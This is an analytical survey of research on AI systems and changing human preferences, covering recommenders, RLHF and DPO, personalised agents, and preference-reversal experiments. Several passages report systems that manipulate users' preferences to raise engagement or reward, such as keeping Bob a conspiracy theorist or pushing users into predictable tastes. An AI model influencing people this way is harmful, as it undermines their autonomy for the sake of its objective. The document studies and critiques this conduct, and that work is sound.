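If the system first observes Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist, the same objective keeps him one. The system shows him conspiracy theories at every step because he wanted them when it learnt his preferences. If he happened to stop believing them, it would influence him to believe them again, even though he would no longer want that. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learnt a client's views on his first day might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of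 thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also change that person, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, which turns him into someone who does not want to be a poet. It then keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that. His later self scores each step of this life at −10, but Carroll and colleagues show that this score could be arbitrarily low without affecting the system's choice.

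A less likely example shows the mechanism more clearly. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. A system that serves his first self makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which his first self scores at 0, up from −1. But his new self, who worries about water and still misses his target, scores the same situation at −5.

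### Eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table's last two columns give the best policy under each objective, one for Bob starting as his original self with a horizon above 2, and one for Derek starting with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong | Expose Bob? | Push Derek? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | It pays to create selves that give high scores | Yes | No |
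| Final reward | The last self, for every step | The system can win approval for anything by changing the person who judges it | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | It can lock the person in, change her anyway, or leave later selves miserable | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the system | It cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her | No | Yes |
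| Constrained real-time reward | The present self, but only under policies that leave her course unchanged | The system may be able to do little or nothing | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | It allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change her | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
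| ParetoUD | Every self she could reach | Often only inaction qualifies | No | No |

Optimising real-time reward leads to a good outcome for Derek and a bad one for Bob, while optimising initial reward does the opposite. Only two of the objectives avoid influencing either man, and they do so by making the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues point out that we do not always want a system to do nothing, since people use tutors and therapists in order to change.

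ParetoUD, which they propose themselves, requires a policy π to be unambiguously desirable. This means that every reachable self must rate it at least as highly as inaction:

E_π[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] ≥ E_noop[Σ R_θ(s, a, s′)] for every θ in Θ

The left side is the total reward that a self with cognitive state θ expects from the policy, and the right side is what the same self expects if the system always does nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must pick one where no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This allows some influence, provided that all the selves approve.

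Bob's original self rates any exposure below inaction, so only inaction passes. The woman's assistant could arrange for her to skip the queue at whichever restaurant she chooses, because both the self that prefers Thai food and the self that prefers Italian would be glad of that, though it could not push her from one cuisine to the other.

The rule gives a veto to selves that may never exist. A self counts as reachable if any policy has some chance of producing it, even a policy that nobody would allow. Suppose the system could also show Bob accurate news, which his original self would welcome and conspiracy-theorist Bob would hate. The rule would forbid showing it, even though only the system's own manipulation could create conspiracy-theorist Bob. Designers could exclude such selves, but they would then have to decide which selves are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

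### What the comparison takes for granted

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function the person could have and how each action changes her from one to another. They study what a system should do with this knowledge, so their work does not show how to infer changing preferences from behaviour. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective is hard even for a system that knows everything about the person. That seems right, but the more cautious objectives also tend to need the evidence that is hardest to get. Real-time reward needs only her reactions as they occur, while natural shifts reward needs the reactions of the self she would have become without the system, and ParetoUD needs those of selves she may never become.

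An appendix to the paper sketches how an analyst might learn a DR-MDP from a large and varied population. The analyst sorts people by cognitive state, infers a reward function from each group's behaviour, and uses records of people over time to estimate how they move between groups. Conspiracy-theorist Bob's evaluations would then come from people who already believe conspiracy theories, so nobody would have to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist to learn them. The method assumes that different people can share a cognitive state, that everyone changes by the same rule, and that the analyst can observe which state each person is in. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people in different cognitive states can behave the same way. The four accounts of the woman's switch to Italian food involve different cognitive states but the same bookings, so an analyst who sorted people by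 behaviour would put all four cases in the same group.

### Estimating the shifts that a recommender would cause

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn how people change without observing their cognitive states. Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products that people see, usually to maximise engagement. The researchers wanted to predict, before anyone deployed a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences.

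Their method starts with records of what past recommenders showed each user and what the user chose. It also needs a model of choice, so the researchers assumed a form of Boltzmann choice that takes account of how common each item is among those on offer. The method then works in four steps:

1. Train a neural network to take a user's history and output a probability for each preference the user might have next.
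2. Combine those probabilities with the choice model to predict the user's next choice, and adjust the network until its predictions match the records.
3. To test a new recommender, let it pick items for the user, draw a simulated choice, and add both to the history.
4. Repeat step 3 to follow the simulated user into the future, and average over many such runs.

The network has no direct data on preferences, so it learns whichever changes in preference best explain the choices, given the choice model. Like the earlier methods for changing rewards, it can infer a change in preference when the person's attention or beliefs changed instead.

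Carroll and colleagues judge the predicted changes by comparing them with "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all, and another is how a person's preferences would change if she could see and consider all the available content without a recommender selecting it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they approximate this case with a recommender that picks items at random. They then ask how much the items a user chose would have been worth to her under her initial preferences, and under those she would have developed with random recommendations. If an item is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 and 0.3 in those two cases, much of its present value comes from changes the recommender made to her preferences. The penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of all three values.

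The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They trained the network on 7,500 records of ten steps each and checked its predictions on another 2,500. Simulated users moved towards preferences that suited the content they expected to see, and some preferences made their choices more predictable than others. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users towards preferences that made them predictable. The table covers recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. It shows the average total value, by each standard, of the items users chose over ten steps.

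| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement, but the items its users chose would have had no value to them under their initial preferences. This recommender drove users' preferences into one small region. The recommender that looked one step ahead had a similar but weaker effect. Adding the penalty to long-term training kept users much closer to both standards. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, though it was about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

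The higher sum for the penalised recommender is not strong evidence that its users were better off, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. It is more informative to test whether the method still works when it has to rely on the learnt model of users. A penalised recommender trained on the learnt model still had the higher true sum, at 15.52 compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the model was least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, which is the one a designer would most need to detect. It estimated that recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, while its estimate of 15.15 for the penalised one was nearly right.

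All these results come from simulated users whose behaviour the researchers designed so that a system would gain by influencing them. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the researchers expect that capturing such effects could take much more data. The method also needs a model of how people choose. When the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong one, its preference estimates remained nearly as good as the best possible. Errors in predicting choices were a useful sign of how wrong the model was, and with real people these are the only errors an observer can check.

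The penalty also does not distinguish manipulation from discovery. Suppose a recommender introduces the woman to documentaries, which she comes to love and would never have found by herself. Documentaries may have little value under her initial preferences and under those she would have developed without the recommender, so the penalty counts against showing them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts can be complete.

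### Generators and users that change together

A recommender chooses from existing content. A generative model, which produces new text or images, can also change what there is to choose from, especially if its developers train later versions on outputs that users liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users' preferences change at the same time.

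In their mathematical model, the generator produces each of a finite number of items with some probability. In every round, users see K of its outputs and keep one, by Boltzmann choice. An item's reward depends on how well its features match the users' current preferences, which a vector w represents. The developers then retrain the generator on a mixture of the outputs that users kept and a fixed set of reference data, such as human-made examples. Finally, the users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of what the new generator produces:

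new w = (1 − β)w + β × (average features of the new outputs)

Here β is the speed at which users adapt, not the carefulness of their choices.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, an item with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely. Suppose a generator produces only Thai and Italian recipes, with 55% Thai at first, and users prefer Thai recipes by 0.1 units. In each round, users see two recipes at a time and choose with a carefulness of 2, and their preferences move halfway towards the generator's output. Thai recipes then make up 76% of the output after five rounds and over 99% after ten, and users come to prefer them almost as strongly as the model allows. If Italian recipes had started with the same small advantage, they would have taken over instead.

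Reference data can prevent this. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough of it, the generator and its users always settle into the same final state, wherever they started. In the example, suppose the reference recipes are half Thai and half Italian. If they make up half of the training data, the output returns to an even mixture and the users become indifferent. If they make up only 10%, the output still ends up about 93% Thai or 93% Italian, depending on which was ahead at first.

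The stable outcome avoids a takeover by one item, but it is worse for an observer who wants to know what users originally preferred. After a takeover, the winning item is at least some evidence of what had an advantage at the start. In the stable outcome, every starting point leads to the same end, so the final preferences contain no information about the original ones. They depend on the reference data instead, so whoever chooses those data also chooses what users will come to like. Wei and colleagues treat this choice of data as a way to steer the system towards a desired level of diversity.

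These conclusions depend on the assumption that people drift towards whatever they see. But people can also get bored, and a woman who has seen only Thai recipes for months may want something else. The model also assumes that the generator is the only influence on preferences, which leaves out friends who might pull a user back.

### Estimating the course without the system

Several of these methods require knowing how the person would have changed without the system. The system's logs cannot show this directly, because they begin when she starts using it and record only choices made from what it offered. Varied records from many past recommenders help an analyst predict the effects of a new one, but having no recommender may be unlike any of them. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having none, because a person who sees random films may discover tastes she would not have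 found on her own.

The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly gives some people the system and makes others wait. The observer would record both groups' choices before the experiment starts and keep tracking them outside the system, because its logs don't cover the people who are waiting. Suppose both groups book Italian restaurants 30% of the time at first. Six months later, the figure is 55% among people with the system and 45% among people without it, whose tastes have changed through friends and fashion. The system's average effect is 10 percentage points, but comparing its users only with their own past would give an estimate of 25.

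Such an experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% level, if the observer uses one booking from each person at the end. Detecting a 2-point difference requires about 9,800 in each group. The experiment also has to last as long as the influence that worries him. A six-month trial gives little evidence about a change of taste that takes two years.

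At the end, everyone should choose from the same complete list of restaurants, with the assistant switched off. If the difference between the groups disappears, the assistant was probably only drawing attention to certain places or making them easier to book. If the difference remains, the assistant has had a lasting effect, though it could have given people information rather than changed their tastes.

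If the woman has the assistant and her friend is waiting for it, the woman's new habits may spread to the friend. The friend's choices then no longer show what happens without the assistant, and the difference between the groups is smaller than the assistant's effect. The observer can reduce this problem by assigning each circle of friends, or each town, to a single group, but he then needs more people.

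Even a perfect experiment measures only the average effect across users. A 10-point effect could mean that one user in ten switched completely or that everyone changed slightly. Nobody can observe the same woman with and without the assistant over the same six months, so to estimate how she would have changed without it, the observer has to assume that she would have changed like similar people in the group that didn't have it. Switching the assistant off in randomly chosen weeks would show its immediate effect on her, but not any lasting change, because that would carry over into the weeks without it.

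The experiment is easiest before a system becomes popular. Once most people use it, those who don't will be unusual, and they will still eat with friends who use it and read its users' reviews. An observer could then compare two versions of the system, which would show how their effects on people differ, but not how people would have changed without either.

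## Changing preferences in the feedback that trains language models

Developers train language models on feedback that many people give at different times. These people's preferences may change while developers are collecting the feedback, and can keep changing after the model is in use. Standard training methods do not account for either change.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most of this feedback consists of comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers usually use these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model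 to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, so the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that need no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model until its own probabilities fit the comparisons. In place of a score for answer y to prompt x, DPO uses

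r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + c(x)

Here π₀ is the probability of the answer before this training and π is the probability now. τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If τ is 1 and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, this implies that raters prefer the first answer to the second 80% of the time.

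Neither method uses information about who made a comparison or when. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour short answers over detailed ones. Every rater might slightly prefer short answers, 60% of raters might always choose them and the rest never, or everyone might have preferred them until a certain month and detailed ones afterwards. In all three cases, short answers get the same lead of ln(60/40), which is about 0.41. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), developers who train a single reward model on pooled data implicitly assume that preferences are stable and similar enough for one objective to represent them.

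The method also assumes that a rater's first impression is the judgement that matters. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people may evaluate an answer differently once they have acted on it. For example, a traveller may rate a confident travel plan highly when she first reads it, but lower her rating after she follows it and misses her train.

Some developers collect all their comparisons before training, while others collect more as training proceeds. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these approaches offline and online RLHF. Newer comparisons help when preferences change, but they help less if developers pool them with the old ones and weight them all equally.

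### A snapshot and a moving average

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) identify two places where developers assume stationarity, meaning that preferences do not change over time. The first is the training target. In both RLHF and DPO, the feedback is fixed when developers collect it, so the finished model keeps serving what raters wanted at that time. The second is personalisation, where an assistant aims to satisfy the preferences it has inferred from its user so far, even though those preferences may be changing.

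Regular updates reduce this problem but leave a delay. In Tomašev and colleagues' mathematical model, an assistant's estimate M of a user's values V changes at each step by the rule

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

If the user's values move a steady distance v at each step, the estimate ends up v/λ behind them. With λ at 0.1, the assistant ends up ten steps out of date. A larger λ shortens the delay, but the formula assumes that the assistant can observe the user's values directly. A real assistant observes only the user's choices, and a larger λ makes it react more to careless ones. The best λ therefore depends on how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to change their minds.

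### The same question on different days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied changing preferences in a serious moral decision. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

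The researchers invited people to five online sessions, with up to three days between them. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. Of 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Those who completed all five took a little over eight days on average.

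The first measure, response stability, is the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match her most common answer. Someone who sees a scenario ten times and picks patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8, so 20% of her answers deviate. On average, participants deviated 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They deviated least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

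The second measure, model stability, concerns the way people decide. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts choices from the eight features. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.7. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

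The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure. The table shows how the fitted models of each group developed.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few important features and relied more and more on the main one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Followed the same trend from a more complex start |
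| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

People in the last group were the hardest to predict. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on each person's own answers, one of them a Bradley-Terry version of the approach behind DPO. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together. On comparisons held back from training, the Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. GPT-2's error rate was only 5 points higher, but it made more errors in every group than the networks trained on each person's answers.

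### Considered change or noise

A higher error rate doesn't show that a method has failed to track a person's changing preferences. If a person gives her usual answer 80% of the time and deviates at random, even a perfect model of her will mispredict 20% of her answers.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found the choice difficult, used more features or took longer to decide. But a person with a fixed preference would also change her answers most often when the choice is close. Under Boltzmann choice with β at 1, she gives the less likely answer 20% of the time if the two patients are 1.4 units apart in her ranking, and 6% of the time if they are 2.8 units apart. A fixed preference could therefore produce the whole observed range.

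Response stability also ignores the order of the answers. Someone who picks A five times and then, after careful thought, picks B five times has the same stability, 0.5, as someone who tosses a coin and gets five of each. The published measure pools reversals within a session with reversals between sessions, but the repeated scenarios could help to tell these two people apart. The first would give the same answer twice within most sessions and change it between early and late ones, while the second would reverse as often within a session as between sessions.

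The evidence for shifting importance also needs to be read carefully. The researchers add up the squared changes in importance from each session to the next, so the total can only grow. In the least stable group, it correlated strongly with session number (0.74), but the correlation would have been positive even if every change were noise from fitting a model to just 60 answers. That group's high total compared with other groups is more informative.

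Models trained on one session and tested on later ones give better evidence of real change, because steady random noise should not make their errors grow. In the least stable group, the Bradley-Terry network's errors grew, and the growth was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions. It was smaller than the gap between the most and least stable groups, which was already about 10 points right after the first session. Participants may have become less careful, which would also make the errors grow.

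Even a clear trend can be hard to interpret. If the people who came to rely on one main feature had worked out what mattered most to them, an AI system should follow their later answers, but if they were tired and took a shortcut, their earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone, even over several sessions, and also need people's reasons. They asked for reasons only at the end of the fifth session, so they could not compare a person's explanations before and after a change.

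The data also cannot show whether other people changed participants' preferences. Participants didn't see each other's answers, and the researchers did not record whom they talked to or what they read between sessions. A participant may have changed her view of patients who drink because a friend told her about a relative with alcoholism, but her record would look the same if she had changed her mind on her own.

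The study does provide a baseline for an experiment on social influence. Researchers could show a random half of participants what others had chosen, then ask everyone the same questions again in private some days later. They would compare how many answers changed in each half, because without a comparison group they could easily mistake ordinary wavering for influence. If each person answered one repeated question, they would need about 900 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in changed answers from 15% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

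### Giving old comparisons less weight

If preferences have changed, a simple response is to trust recent comparisons more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO in this way. They let the reward depend on time and multiply each comparison's contribution to training by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is the date of the comparison and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO.

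Suppose developers collect the same number of comparisons each month for a year. Raters choose short answers 73% of the time for ten months and 27% of the time in the last two. Ordinary pooling gives 65%, so the model learns to write short answers. With γ at 0.5 per month, the weighted share is about 38%, so the model correctly learns to favour detailed answers.

These weights make the estimate less precise. The year's data give only about as much information as three months of equally weighted comparisons, so if preferences had not changed at all, the margin of error would be twice as wide as with ordinary pooling. The developers have to choose γ without knowing how fast preferences change.

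The method needs a date for every comparison. For their guarantee, Son and colleagues also assume that the total change in the reward is limited, although the reward may change abruptly. The theory applies to a simplified kind of language model and requires the data to cover the relevant answers well enough. In experiments, the method clearly outperformed ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not.

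These experiments simulated changing preferences and did not follow people whose preferences changed. In some tests, the researchers labelled comparisons with one automatic reward model and then switched to another, either suddenly or gradually. In others, they used differences of opinion between groups of people. This second kind of test resembles what can happen in practice when developers hire new raters. If January's raters like short answers and December's like detailed ones, the method will come to favour detailed answers even though no rater has changed their mind.

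### Correcting an agent after it acts

A personal assistant can learn about a change in preferences from the user. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps a written memory of each user's preferences. The agent asks a question before acting if the memory doesn't settle what to do, and it revises the memory if the user corrects the agent afterwards.

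Suppose the agent has noted that a user likes Coke, but she now prefers Sprite. The agent has no reason to ask, so it brings Coke, and it will keep doing so if it never learns from her reaction. Liang and colleagues prove that without feedback after acting, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. If the agent updates its memory after the first mistake that follows each change, it makes at most one mistake per change. With 1,000 drink orders and five changes, that is at most five mistakes. An agent that ignored corrections would make 500 mistakes if her preference changed only once, halfway through.

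Questions before acting deal with tasks on which the agent knows that it is unsure. If these are a fraction q of all tasks, and the agent asks k well-chosen questions with m possible answers each, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

K + qT / mᵏ

With 1,000 tasks, 30% of them unclear, and two questions with four possible answers each, the second term is 300/16, or about 19.

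The first result depends on the agent being allowed to ask questions only when it is unsure. An agent that occasionally asked "Still Coke?" would also discover the change, but it would ask some unnecessary questions.

The proof also assumes that a correction reveals the right action, and that one correction is enough to repair the memory. Real answers are less reliable, as the kidney experiment shows. Suppose a user usually asks for Coke, but asks for Sprite on a random 10% of days. An agent that always brings Coke is wrong on 10% of days. One that rewrites its memory after every correction brings whatever she wanted the day before, and is wrong on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of days, although her usual preference never changes.

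Company can cause the same problem. If the woman from the earlier sections wants tea when her friend visits and coffee otherwise, her preference changes twice per visit, when the friend arrives and when the friend leaves. With weekly visits, K grows in proportion to time, so the guarantee is little help. The agent can avoid this by storing the circumstances along with the preference, as in Liang and colleagues' example of a user who wants tea when she is sleepy. But it has to learn that the woman's preference depends on her friend's visits.

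The researchers tested the agent on household robot tasks and online shopping. They first let it learn the preferences of simulated users, then gave those users new personas. The agent adapted faster with both kinds of feedback than with either alone. The personas changed on the researchers' schedule, so the tests don't show how the agent would handle a user who is only partly persuaded or just being polite.

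### When only some users change

Discounting all old data loses useful information if most people's preferences, or most of one person's, stay the same. A user who starts to want longer explanations probably still wants them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets selectively. For each prompt, the system chooses one of several language models' answers and receives the user's rating of only that answer.

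A small neural network predicts the rating, and the system also tracks how much evidence it has about each kind of answer. Normally this confidence can only grow. PEARL reduces it again when a prediction is surprisingly wrong, but only for the features of the answer that caused the error. The system also keeps a running average of its errors for each user:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

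If the average is 0.05 and the next error is 0.4, the average jumps to about 0.3, and the system starts trying answers it is less sure about. This is the basis for the claim that PEARL detects a change after one interaction. A single careless rating would cause the same jump, although a few accurate predictions would bring the average back down.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that a system that never updates keeps losing reward in proportion to time after preferences reverse. If half of users reverse and the best answer for them is now worth 0.4 more than the one the system chooses, it loses at least 2,000 units over the next 10,000 interactions. They also derive a bound for PEARL and summarise it as a loss that depends on the number of users who changed, not on the total number. For this they assume that:

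- extreme random errors in ratings are rare
- the system's measure of its own uncertainty is accurate
- its average error for a user settles down while her preferences are stable
- the total amount of change is limited

The summary is a little too generous, because users who haven't changed also add to the bound, in proportion to the number of interactions and the system's remaining error for them. Their share is negligible only if the system already predicts them almost perfectly. The bound is also too loose to be very informative about the experiment. With the experiment's settings, the paper puts the loss for each changed user on the order of 215, but each user has only about 33 interactions, with a loss of at most 1 in each.

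The case for PEARL therefore rests mainly on its test results. The tests use PRISM, a collection of 1,500 people's real ratings of answers from 21 language models. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a system that kept learning but always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating. It scored 2.5 points more than the best competing neural method, and 3 to 10 points more than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A system that never updated scored 48.0, below random choice at 53.7. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as always choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating.

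The researchers started with real people's ratings and created the drift artificially by flipping the ratings of some users. In the version they analyse mathematically, a user who rated three answers 85, 60 and 40 would then rate them 40, 65 and 85. Someone who valued accurate answers would suddenly prefer inaccurate ones, which is very different from wanting more detail.

### Programmed drift and influence between people

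The table compares where the change in preferences came from in each work.

| Work | Source of the change | Influence between people |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Real people answering again over several days | Not recorded |
| Son and colleagues | A switch between reward models or groups | None |
| Liang and colleagues | New personas for simulated users | None |
| Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy | Flipped ratings for some users | None |
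| Tomašev and colleagues | Equations for simulated users | A pull towards neighbours |

When researchers program how preferences drift, they know what each user wants at every moment and can measure errors exactly. But every change in feedback then reflects a change in what the user wants, so these tests cannot show whether a method would mistake deference to a friend, or a new belief, for a new preference.

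They also leave out how influence spreads and fades. Friends may change one after another, so one user's new ratings could help a system anticipate another's, but PEARL tracks each user's errors separately. In the experiments on social influence, most effects weakened within days or months. If the raters in the earlier example went back to preferring short answers in the thirteenth month, ordinary pooling would identify their preference correctly, but the discounted estimate would not.

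Tomašev and colleagues include influence between people. In their simulations, each user's values move towards the average of her neighbours' values, the values that suit her circumstances and her assistant's record of her past values. If two connected groups have circumstances that suit values of +1 and −1, and neighbours pull as strongly as circumstances, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. An observer would then see only a third of the disagreement that would exist without the influence. However, the researchers chose the strength of the neighbours' pull rather than estimating it from people.

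One of their theorems suggests why such influence is hard to detect in pooled feedback. If everyone's circumstances are the same, and any two neighbours influence each other equally, the population's average values change in the same way whether the influence is strong or absent. Developers who tracked only the average could not tell whether people were changing each other's minds. They would need to keep each rater's answers separate, with dates and some record of whose opinions the rater had seen.

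## Whether there is a prior preference to find

Many participants in the kidney experiment gave different answers to the same question within a few days. They may have had a preference and reported it carelessly, or their preference may have changed. But some may have had no view about these patients until the researchers asked, and then formed one. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while choosing or answering a question.

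When several reward functions fit a person's behaviour, more evidence may show which one is right. But if the woman had never compared Thai and Italian food before her friend brought it up, she had no earlier ranking for an observer to find.

### A choice and a price that disagree

Much of the evidence for constructed preferences comes from research on gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between pairs of bets, and later to put a price on each bet separately. Each pair had a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a larger one. The two were worth about the same on average. Someone with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet she would choose.

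Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with one student who did not. His safe bet gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance of losing 100, so its average value was

(35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386

His long shot gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 in 36 of losing 150, an expected value of about 385 points. He chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. But when he named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he asked 400 points for the safe bet every time, and 500, 650 and then 550 for the long shot.

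The interviewer showed the student how his answers could lose him points. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells her the safe bet for 401. He now has neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she can start again. The student saw the problem but could not find an answer he wanted to change. He thought 399 seemed too low a price for the long shot, and he still said he would be happier playing the safe bet. The trick depends on him paying as much for a bet as he would ask when selling it. He agreed to that, but people usually offer less as buyers than they demand as sellers.

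Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the prize and lower it for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. The student defended his price of 550 points as about a third of the prize, to match his roughly one-in-three chance of winning, but this ignores the 150 points he would probably lose. A choice between two bets doesn't provide a number to start from, so the prize influences it less.

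The table shows how often choices and prices disagreed, as a share of all pairs.

| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Carelessness is a poor explanation for this pattern. In the largest group, people chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Random errors around a fixed ranking could produce both figures only if the choices were almost coin flips. Yet participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale where 3 meant "strong", and their ratings were just as high when their prices later contradicted their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the research in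 Las Vegas and found reversals even for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

These results do not prove that people had no ranking. The student may have preferred the safe bet, with only his prices distorted. Or the price may have been his considered judgement and the choice a nervous reaction. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right, and an observer who sees only one kind of answer won't notice the conflict.

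The researchers also matched the bets in value. If the safe bet had paid 4,000 points, almost everyone would have chosen it and given it the higher price. People probably have a partial ranking and fill in the gaps according to how they are asked. An observer could therefore ask in several ways and keep only the comparisons that always come out the same. This would leave the student's two bets unranked.

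Asking repeatedly can change the answers. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. These are also the cases in which an observer most needs to ask again. Varying the order of the questions between people would help, but the observer would then learn about the group rather than about any one person.

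### Preferences built from reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so it is a mistake to treat a preference ranking as basic. The paper describes a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs the standards against each other if she can, and then decides.

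Suppose the woman cares about good food and about being a good friend. She scores the Thai restaurant 3 for food and 1 for friendship, and the Italian one 2 for food and 3 for friendship. On most Fridays she gives friendship a quarter of the weight of food, so the Thai restaurant wins by 3.25 to 2.75. When her friend has had a bad week, she weighs the two equally, and the Italian restaurant wins by 5 to 4. Her values and her judgements of the restaurants are the same on both evenings, but she constructs a different ranking each time. An observer who recorded only the rankings would conclude that her preferences were unstable, and could not predict what she would do if a different friend had a bad week.

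Sometimes a person cannot weigh her standards against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra £100 in one country should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to give each country a number, so it wrongly represents her as either preferring one or being exactly indifferent.

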